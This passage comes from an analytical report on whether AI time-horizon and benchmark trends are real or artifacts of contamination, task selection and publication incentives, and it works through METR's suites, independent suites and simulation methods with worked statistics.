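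The results on harder tasks give more cause for doubt. On problems that take people one to four hours, all of the ten best submissions lost at least 20% of their score. However, this is based on few tasks. The top submission solved 19 of 42, made up of 9 of the 25 that remained after filtering and 10 of the 17 suspect ones. The gap between those two success rates is only about one and a half standard errors. The ten submissions faced the same tasks and seven used closely related models, so their agreement adds little evidence. The filter may also select for difficulty, since a fix that programmers later rewrote may have been awkward to begin with. Wu and colleagues conclude that SWE-bench Verified can still reflect genuine trends, although its scores are inflated. Their overall figures support that, but the results on the longest tasks, which matter most for recent time horizons, remain uncertain.

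Scores can also fall on recent items because a model's knowledge is out of date. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff, by at most 4%. Leaked cases could explain this, but so could outdated medical knowledge. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on exams newer than the models' training data. Programming tasks usually depend less on recent facts, but a model can fail on new code if it was trained before a library changed.

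### Hidden tests and crowded leaderboards

Keeping test questions secret might seem a cheaper remedy than writing new ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that hiding the test data had no protective effect against saturation. By saturation they mean that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They measure it with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

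saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is calculated as if a test of n questions had only √n questions. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test of 400 questions, the standard error is about 10 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

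This index doesn't measure the gap between scores on old and fresh tasks. Five models can all score about 90% because they have seen the answers or because they have mastered the subject. The finding therefore means that keeping test data private did not keep top scores apart, but it leaves open whether doing so stopped leaked answers from inflating them. It also rests on only 8 benchmarks with private test data, compared with 52 public ones. Private tests also differ from fresh ones because developers can still train for a private test's known format and subject.

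Akhtar and colleagues also report that larger tests are less saturated. Some of this follows from the formula. With 10,000 questions instead of 400, the same scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.47. Benchmarks over five years old had an average index of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for those under two, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### What changed when METR enlarged its suite

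The closest test of the time-horizon trend on fresh tasks is METR's move from its first suite, Time Horizon 1, to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the instructions or human completion times of another 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The removed and revised tasks were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

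The new tasks are fresh only in a limited sense. All 73 come from HCAST, METR's own collection, which had already supplied many of the original tasks. METR added them because they had since passed its quality checks. About two thirds of the tasks in the enlarged suite were also in the old one. Even so, if developers had trained heavily on the tasks in the first suite, adding the new ones should have slowed the measured trend somewhat.

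The trend did not slow on the new suite. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this isn't strong confirmation of the trend, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both long-run lines start from the same three points. Running those models on the new suite would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

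When calculated from end points, the long-run doubling time barely changes with the new suite. Between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, it is 189 days with the old value for Opus 4.5 and 187 with the new one. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, it falls from 172 days to 151. Progress since 2023 looks faster mainly because GPT-4's value fell. The change of suite added 0.77 doublings to that second interval, with 0.63 coming from the drop in GPT-4's value from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and 0.15 from the rise in Opus 4.5's value from 289 minutes to 320.

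Four models have results for both sets of tasks on METR's new test software, which isolates the effect of the tasks:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on enlarged suite | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 57 minutes | 0.0 |
| o3 | 78 minutes | 119 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 270 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.2 |

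From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 102 days on the old tasks and 93 on the enlarged suite. This is some evidence that training for the original tasks did not produce the recent slope. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of task selection, because METR chose both sets. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Suites built by other organisations test the effect of task selection more directly.

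Another weakness is that METR has measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. In the first suite it had measured 6 of 14. If these estimates are wrong, the time horizons are wrong too, even on fresh tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, and this doubled Opus 4.5's horizon but left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting the error would remove one of the 6.5 doublings between them and lengthen the doubling time from 151 days to 179. The real effect on Opus 4.5 would be smaller, because its horizon of about five hours also depends on shorter tasks. For models with horizons beyond eight hours, nearly all tasks of similar length have estimated times.

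### Predicting success on unfamiliar kinds of task

In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian published *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which uses METR's data to test how well the time a task takes humans predicts an AI system's success on kinds of task that were not used to fit the curve. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted their curves to four, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once.

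They compared curves of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, α is the system's ability, and β is a slope that all systems share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. METR's approach makes f a straight line, so that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend, as long as it never fell.

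The curve predicted the left-out families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures, which combine proper scoring rules with different task weightings. It is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it is nearly flat. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the straight line did about as well for the strongest systems. Human time is therefore a good guide to difficulty over most of METR's range, including for unfamiliar families, but a poor one between 2 and 30 minutes.

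GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch. The position of a straight line fitted to curved data depends on which tasks are in the suite, which may help explain why the estimate for GPT-4 moved so much when METR changed the tasks. The doubling times since 2023 start from that estimate.

Leaving out task families is a weaker test than writing new tasks. The curve was fitted without the left-out tasks, but the AI systems had attempted them like all the others, and METR had chosen them in the same way. If developers had trained for METR's kind of task in general, scores on the left-out families would have risen too.

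Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them back into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task a system can handle. Its roughly straight line would then mean that ability has risen steadily, however ability converts into hours.

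A forecast about month-long tasks relies on that conversion, and the data for it stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why longer tasks should continue the line. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and each doubling of human time adds half a unit of difficulty, so the horizon doubles twice a year. Beyond 30 hours, the horizon would double ten times a year if each doubling of human time added only a tenth of a unit, but once a year if it added a full unit. The measured trend would change in either case, even though the systems were still improving at the same pace.

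## Do independently built test suites show the same trend?

The time-horizon trend did not slow when METR enlarged its suite, but METR picked the tasks both times. If its way of picking tasks produces the trend, a suite that other people built by other rules should show a different one. So far, time horizons on separately built suites in software, mathematics and cybersecurity have doubled every few months since 2024. The lengths of those horizons differ between suites much more than the doubling times do, and a large survey of ordinary work tasks suggests much slower improvement on any given task.

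### What counts as agreement

Two suites can agree about several things:

- Direction: scores rise on both. This is weak evidence, because scores rise on most benchmarks.
- Shape: both rise along the same kind of curve. The suites need a common scale for this comparison, since a straight line in index units can be an exponential in hours.
- Slope: both improve at the same rate in comparable units.
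- Date of acceleration: if the pace changed, it changed at about the same time on both.

The doubling time looks like a unit that any two suites could share, but it depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Let β be the drop in the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), each time the human time doubles. Then:

doublings per year = yearly gain in log-odds on a fixed task / β

Suppose a model's chance of completing one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 80% in a year, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. The horizon has then doubled 2.3 times if β is 0.6, but almost 14 times if β is 0.1.

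### What suites share despite separate authors

Suites by different authors usually test the same few dozen models. They also take items from the same sources. For example, Ho and colleagues' capability index and METR's comparison of domains both include SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and several mathematics and science benchmarks. Epoch AI supplied many of the scores for both.

Builders also tend to select for difficulty in the same way. Kwa and colleagues note that the questions in HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam were filtered against the best language models of the time. In its collection, the source of the index, Epoch AI favours benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Most builders also want automatic scoring, which restricts them to tasks with checkable answers, and many run models in similar harnesses.

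These shared features can push the suites' errors in the same direction. The formula used earlier for successive models, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the effective number of suites, where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.3, twenty suites count as 20 / 6.7, or about three. Adding more suites of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

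ρ is the correlation between the suites' errors, where a suite's error is the difference between its slope and the slope it would show if it measured capability perfectly. Two suites whose scores both climb from 20% to 80% have highly correlated scores, as they should if models really improved, but their errors may still be independent. Nobody can calculate ρ directly from the scores, because a bias that steepens every suite's slope equally looks exactly like faster progress, so the value of 0.3 is an assumption.

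### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. It found these results as of mid-2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes, some longer | 2 to 6 months |
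| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

No domain clearly showed slower-than-exponential growth. Computer use improved at a similar rate to software, but its level was different. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. Driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year compared with three for software.

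For some of these slopes, METR had only a benchmark's overall score and could not estimate β, so it assumed 0.6, the average from its own suite. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true β is much higher, and METR found that assuming 0.6 overstated how fast the horizon grew. Many of the human times are also estimates. METR warns that any one benchmark's result is noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

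The method breaks down on video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that line would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of ability because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video matters for the answer, and even the length of the relevant part had little or no relation to success. METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half the models. A β below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

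### Estimates for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has several estimates based on different tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own suite of self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps this estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also fitted METR's software data over a similar period and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

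The match is close, but AISI's estimate had been 8 months as recently as November 2025. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. The figures for those models are very uncertain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

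AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower.

Two other estimates give similar recent growth rates. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five cybersecurity benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

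The three recent cybersecurity estimates put the doubling time at 4.7 to 5.7 months, longer than either figure for METR's data. METR's own fit in January 2026, for the 50% horizon since 2024, was 89 days, or 2.9 months. AISI's estimate for METR's 80% horizon is closer, at 4.2 months. The cybersecurity estimates support rapid exponential growth, but not at exactly the same rate.

The horizons themselves differ much more. Peters put the best 50% horizon at six minutes in mid-2025, when METR's was well over an hour. Peters later agreed with a reader that the human times may explain much of the gap, because many were estimates anchored to times from one hacking benchmark, which are hard to compare with other completion times. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

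### A survey of ordinary work

The suite most unlike METR's comes from a group at MIT. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks that were at least partly text-based and collected answers from 41 models. Workers with experience of each task rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

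Models reached that standard 60% of the time overall. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which seems to strongly support METR's trend or an even faster one.

Success in the survey barely depends on task length. A tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningful. Mertens and colleagues point out that a nearly flat curve produces a very short doubling time even if models hardly improve, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

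With the formula for doublings per year, the two suites can be compared on a fixed task:

| | METR's suite | Survey of work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lost per doubling of task length | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | about 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Log-odds gained per year on a fixed task | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Success after a year, starting from 50% | 86% | 59% |

The survey shows faster progress than METR when measured by doubling time, but five times slower progress on a fixed task. The size of that fivefold gap depends on METR's β. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's data and got a drop of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. With that value, METR's yearly gain would be 1.0, still almost three times the survey's.

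Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the flat curve. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data left its curve steep. Errors in the reported task times could flatten the survey's curve, but the typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. They think the most likely explanation is a difference in the kind of task, since METR's are mostly software problems with definite answers.

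But subject matter alone can't be the reason. Among the survey's computer and mathematical occupations, the drop was 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as in the whole sample. The form of the tasks and the method of scoring seem to matter more. An automatic test may fail a program for one error, while a reader may accept a document with a minor flaw. The computer and mathematical tasks also took people 20 hours on average, yet the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, so the reported time may cover much more work than the models had to do. However, if the word limit hurt performance on long tasks most, it would have made the curve steeper.

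### Predicting time horizons from a capability index

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could predict METR's time horizons. The index uses neither METR's tasks nor human completion times. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon for a random selection of about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the other 40%. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than using the average horizon for every model, even though it consists of software tasks.

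The result shows that the two measures order models in much the same way, but the random split makes the test fairly easy. Most models in the second group were released between models in the first, so the line mostly had to interpolate, not predict later models. Any two measures that rise over the same years will also predict each other to some extent. Release date alone fits the horizons of Kwa and colleagues' 12 frontier models with an R² of at least 0.96. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers different models and has no held-out group, but it shows why the index should be compared with release date as a baseline. A stricter test would check whether models that score higher on the index than their release date predicts also have longer horizons than their release date predicts.

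The index can't independently confirm METR's slope either. Its rise of 0.55 units a year converts to a doubling time of about four months, but Ho and colleagues estimated that conversion from METR's own horizons. If the index had risen twice as fast over the same period, the fitted conversion would have halved and given about the same doubling time. The index does provide evidence about the trend's shape, since it rises roughly in a straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially.

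Ho and colleagues fitted a single break in the index and estimated its date from the data. The break came in April 2024, when the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Kwa and colleagues had seen a possible speedup in 2024 by a factor of 1.75, from a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one. Not all measures show a change, and the earlier backtest found no clear one on WeirdML V2. Several of the faster estimates also start in 2024 because analysts chose that date, so they aren't independent evidence of when the change happened.

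### Benchmarks that companies publicise

If companies train for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. The other benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks released in 2024 or later. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. To put the two estimates on one scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

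Models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, equivalent to two or three months of progress or a time horizon 1.6 times as long. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks into groups 100 times for each reference. The p-value, the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They concluded that the data gave no statistically significant evidence of optimization or selective reporting.

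They don't report the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, but the average p-value allows a rough estimate. If the random differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions. A true difference of 0.12 would reach the usual 5% threshold only about one time in five. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it were 0.3 to 0.4 units, or at least six months of progress. The null result is evidence against very large inflation, but it can't rule out a difference as large as the one they observed.

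The grouping is also imperfect, because a company can report a score without training for the benchmark, or train on similar tasks without reporting a score. If training for programming in general raises scores on both groups, comparing them won't reveal it. The test also measures the average gap between the groups, but the gap would distort the slope of the trend only if it grew over time.

### Can every suite inherit the same bias?

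Even if many suites agree, a critic can still doubt the trend, because most builders choose tasks in similar ways and developers can train for any test with automatic scoring. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index has most of the limitations of the benchmarks it combines. METR notes that builders may choose fields where they expect progress soon, which would exclude fields where progress is slow from the comparison.

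Repeating the analysis with fewer benchmarks doesn't answer this objection. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median slope was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produces the trend, but a bias shared by all the benchmarks would remain in every random selection.

Suites that select tasks by different rules can expose a shared bias. If the trend comes from choosing tasks just beyond the best models' reach, it should weaken when builders ignore what models can do. The MIT survey comes closer to doing this than most benchmarks because it starts from a list of what people do at work. Tesla's driving record is even less like an ordinary benchmark. As the critic would expect, both show slower progress, measured by success on a fixed task in the survey and by doubling time in driving.

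These two cases don't settle the matter. Driving is a different skill from programming, and people scored the survey's answers. The survey's designers also selected their tasks, keeping only those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. A more decisive test would be to draw software tasks at random from companies' work records, time the same kind of professionals as METR did, and score the results the same way. If the slope matched METR's, task selection would be a much less plausible explanation for the trend.

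### What a disagreement can mean

Two suites may disagree because one contains an artifact, because their domains progress at different rates, or because they use different scales. Kwa and colleagues found an example of different scales when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. Both suites test programming, so a difference in domain is unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

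Kwa and colleagues traced at least part of the difference to the human times. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code, whereas METR timed contractors who were new to it. The estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 8 to 64 contractor minutes, or three doublings. If the estimates are four times too low for the easy tasks but correct for the hard ones, the recorded horizon rises from 2 to 64 minutes, or five doublings. The slope changes because the error varies with task length. The same percentage error on every task would only shift the trend up or down.

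Two suites could also give very different horizons for the same model merely because different people were timed on the tasks. In a small set of METR's own programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

Researchers can check whether the suites differ in scale by timing the same people on both, or by comparing success on fixed tasks. If a gap remains, they can apply the same selection rule and scoring method to both domains. If the gap persists, it probably reflects a difference between the domains, but if it appears only when the selection rules differ, it is probably an artifact.

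The gap between METR's suite and the MIT survey remains on fixed tasks, but the two differ in subject, selection and scoring. Experienced programmers could rate models' work on METR's tasks using the survey's 1-to-9 scale, which would isolate the effect of scoring. If the curve flattened and the yearly gain shrank, automatic scoring would explain much of the difference. If neither changed, the difference would have to come from the tasks the two groups chose.

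## How can a simulation test whether selection made the trend?

Test suites by different builders can agree and still share a bias from the way people select tasks and models. Nobody can rerun the history of AI with different selection habits, but a researcher can write a program in which AI ability moves irregularly, apply realistic selection rules to the results, and see whether a smooth trend appears. Researchers have only begun to publish such simulations for AI, but biologists and economists have used them for decades.

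### From an irregular process to a fitted line

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose an irregular process for true ability. For example, ability might stay flat for a random period, a year on average, and then jump by about 12 points.
2. Generate tasks of varying difficulty and let simulated models attempt them. Each model's score then contains noise, because it attempts a limited number of tasks and sometimes gets lucky.
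3. Apply the selection rules. The simulated builder drops tasks that are too easy or too hard, the simulated developers hold back some models, and some results never appear.
4. Fit the trend with the same method that produced the real one. For time horizons, this means both of METR's fits, the logistic curves and the trend line.
5. Record the slope, the scatter of the points around the line, and the largest jump between one record and the next.
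6. Repeat the process thousands of times with new random numbers.
7. Compare the values from the real trend with the spread of simulated ones.

The choice in step 1 depends on the question. To test whether selection could have made the trend smooth, the researcher gives the irregular process the same average pace as the real trend. To test whether selection could have produced the slope, the researcher keeps ability constant or lets it rise more slowly than the real trend.

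Step 4 matters because the fitting method can smooth or distort the data. For example, a logistic curve fitted to a suite with few long tasks may consistently overestimate or underestimate the strongest models' abilities. If the simulation used a simpler fit, any difference between the simulated and real trends might come from the change of method.

The largest jump is often more revealing than R², which can be high even for a staircase.

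### The simulation p-value

To make the comparison in step 7, the researcher counts how many simulated trends are at least as extreme as the real one:

p = (1 + runs at least as extreme) / (1 + all runs)

The definition of an extreme run depends on the explanation being tested. If the explanation is that selection smoothed an irregular process, the question is whether the simulation can produce a trend as smooth as the real one, so a run counts as extreme if its largest jump is no larger than the real trend's. Suppose the largest jump in the real data is 5 points, and 29 of 999 simulated trends have no jump above 5 points. Then p is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03, which means this process and these selection rules would rarely produce a trend so smooth.

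The formula adds 1 to both counts because it treats the real trend as one more run. If the simulated process and rules accurately described what happened, the real trend would be equally likely to have any rank among the runs. Adding 1 also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs could justify. With 999 runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

Researchers should choose the main statistic before they see the results. If they test three independent statistics, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 by luck is 14%.

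A high p-value is harder to interpret. If p is 0.40, selection could easily have produced a trend this smooth from irregular progress, but the test may be unable to tell irregular progress from regular progress. To check, the researcher runs the same pipeline on a regular process, in which ability rises steadily, and calculates a p-value for each resulting trend. If only 10% of these trends have a p-value below 0.05, the test misses regular progress 90% of the time, so a p-value of 0.40 is only weak evidence that progress was irregular.

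The regular process also shows how much the selection rules change the slope. If ability rises by 12 points a year and the fitted line rises by 15, the rules add 3 points a year even when progress is perfectly smooth.

### How far luck can raise a record

Two examples are simple enough to work out without a computer. In the first, every model has the same true score of 70%, and chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the sampling noise of a 500-question test. The frontier series still rises, because it consists of the luckiest results so far.

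If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 10 results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it. As the number of results grows from 10 to 100, the expected rise in the frontier is:

2 × (2.51 − 1.54) = 1.9 points

Even measured from the first result, the expected rise is only 5 points, whereas many benchmark records have risen by tens of points. Developers would have to publish roughly 10^50 results for luck alone to raise the record by 30 points.

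Luck also produces a trend with the wrong shape. If ability is constant and results arrive at a steady rate, the frontier climbs quickly at first and then almost stops, because the chance that the latest of n results sets a new record is 1/n. A hundred results therefore produce about five records on average, counting the first, and about three of them fall among the first ten results.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, work out this bias for classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to data. If m independent classifiers have the same true accuracy, then

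P(the best makes at most z errors) = 1 − (1 − P_z)^m

where P_z is the probability that one classifier makes at most z errors. Their simplest case is predicting coin flips, where nobody can do better than 50% in the long run. One guesser has a probability of only 0.0002 of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. Among 1,000 guessers, the probability that at least one does so is 18%.

The bias is much smaller on tests of realistic size. The table shows the expected best score when every classifier has a true accuracy of 90%.

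| Classifiers | Test questions | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

Testing fifty times as many classifiers adds only 0.6 points to the bias, which shrinks further under more realistic assumptions. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the 1,000 true accuracies between 87.5% and 90% and let the classifiers make similar mistakes, the expected best score on 3,000 questions fell to 91.01%. They also examined a public competition to predict obesity risk, with 3,498 teams and 13,840 test cases. The winner scored 91.16%, and they estimate the best true accuracy at 90.62%. The correction is only half a point, but about a third of the teams scored above the corrected figure.

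Luck can also hide progress. Suppose 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, have taken the 3,000-question test, and someone then builds one with a true accuracy of 91.05%. The new classifier has only about a 10% chance of reaching the expected top score among the first 1,000. The record may then stay the same even though ability has risen, so a flat stretch in a frontier series is weak evidence that progress stopped.

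Time horizons are much noisier than test scores. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If every model had that much independent noise, picking the best of 100 models instead of the best of 10 would add another 0.9 doublings. The horizon grew by nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, so luck can't explain the long-run trend. The real effect of selection is probably even smaller, because the models share much of their error. Over a single year, though, even half a doubling could noticeably change the slope.

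*The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for the same bias and for an error in the opposite direction. Different models answer different questions correctly, so the best single model understates what a user could achieve by combining several models and running some repeatedly. After both corrections, the error rate was 82% lower than that of the best single model. A simulation therefore has to define the frontier in the same way as the real trend, either as the best single result or as the best result anyone could get using all the models together.

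### Large jumps released in small steps

In the second example, ability really does rise, but only once a year, when a developer makes a discovery worth 12 points. The developer then releases a model every quarter and lets each one improve on the last by 3 points. Over the first two years, the scores look like this:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
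| True ability | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Best published score | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |

If the pattern continues for four years, straight lines fitted to the two series give these results:

| | True ability | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, points per year | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| R² | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Typical distance from the line | 3.3 points | 0 |
| Largest rise in one quarter | 12 points | 3 points |

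Selection has completely hidden the jumps but barely changed the yearly pace. The small difference in slope depends on where in the cycle the series starts and ends, and it shrinks as the series gets longer.

A forecaster who extends the published line will predict next year's scores correctly, even though the line gives a false picture of how progress happens. That false picture would matter to someone who wants to know how suddenly a company's internal AI systems can improve. For example, a regulator who sees only 3-point steps might not prepare for a 12-point jump.

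The R² of the raw staircase is already 0.94, so it barely changes, while the largest rise falls by three quarters. Noise would make this contrast less clear but would not remove it. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the change between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and most 12-point jumps would still stand out from 3-point steps.

The example assumes that the developer is free to choose what it releases and when. If a rival makes the same discovery and releases a model with the full 12-point gain, the published record jumps too. So a simulation of this kind should include several developers and an assumption about how often they make the same discovery at about the same time. Ge and colleagues' product of S-curves shows that a few separate technologies can also produce a smooth line without selection.

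### Researchers who stop once they beat the record

Progress can come out in small steps even if nobody plans it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, an online post by an AI safety researcher, starts with progress on the ImageNet image-recognition test, which looks smooth over about seven years even though only ten or so advances account for most of the improvement. Growth in computation explains part of the smoothness. Greenblatt suggests that another part comes from researchers working on a new method until it beats the record and then publishing it.

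The main example is batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network during training. It was a large advance, and Greenblatt thinks removing it would badly damage current models even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%, a reduction of about one error in 40. (An image counts as an error if the right label is not among the model's five best guesses.) The gain was probably this small because the inventors had no reason to keep improving the result once they held the record.

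Greenblatt allows for an exception when a new method makes it easy to beat the record by a wide margin, as seems to have happened with ResNet, a network design that lets information skip layers. Greenblatt concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks may not carry over to a future in which people invest far more in AI and have different incentives.

Readers raised several objections:

- Publishing small gains adds points to the curve between large advances, but it doesn't prevent a large advance. One reader therefore thought the argument had little bearing on whether progress would be sudden just before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).
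- The incentives may not change. Another reader expected many people to be working hard for tiny improvements at that stage too, on whatever measure they cared about. A reply in the thread pointed out that a jump could still come from a simple, powerful idea that everyone had missed.
- ImageNet had stopped being a good measure. Once accuracy passes 90%, the percentage scale leaves little room for improvement, some of the labels are wrong, and most progress happens elsewhere.

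The last objection is a fair criticism of ImageNet's later years, but it explains the batch normalization result less well. ResNet beat the record by much more later that year, so a large gain was still possible. Greenblatt's argument is weaker for resting mainly on one paper. Its authors may have stopped because they held the record, or because they ran out of computing time or didn't yet know how to get the most from their method.

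A simulation can turn the argument into a rule with a testable consequence. Each simulated team improves its model until it beats the record by some small margin, then publishes and leaves any further gain to others. New records should then cluster just above the old ones, however long the old ones had stood. If teams instead published everything they could achieve, new records would usually beat year-old records by more than month-old ones.

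This rule can also change the slope. In the second example, four 3-point steps added up to the full 12 points of each discovery. If each release improved on the last by only 2 points, published scores would rise by 8 points a year while ability rose by 12, so the unpublished gain would grow by 4 points a year. After three years, a single developer with different incentives could raise the record by 12 points at once. The unpublished gain is unlikely to last long in a competitive field, because anyone who notices it can claim the record.

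### Mutual funds that were only lucky to survive

In a well-studied case from finance, a simulation of selection first seemed to explain a pattern, but later evidence overturned the explanation. Studies around 1990 found that mutual funds with good returns in one period tended to do well in the next, which suggested that some managers had real skill. But many databases listed only the funds still in business. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) argued that leaving out the closed funds could by itself make past returns seem to predict future ones, and gave numerical examples in which the effect was as strong as the published evidence.

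Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely replicated that simulation. They created 600 imaginary funds with no skill, some with much more volatile returns than others. Each year for four years they removed the worst-performing 10%, which left 393 funds. They ran the simulation 5,000 times.

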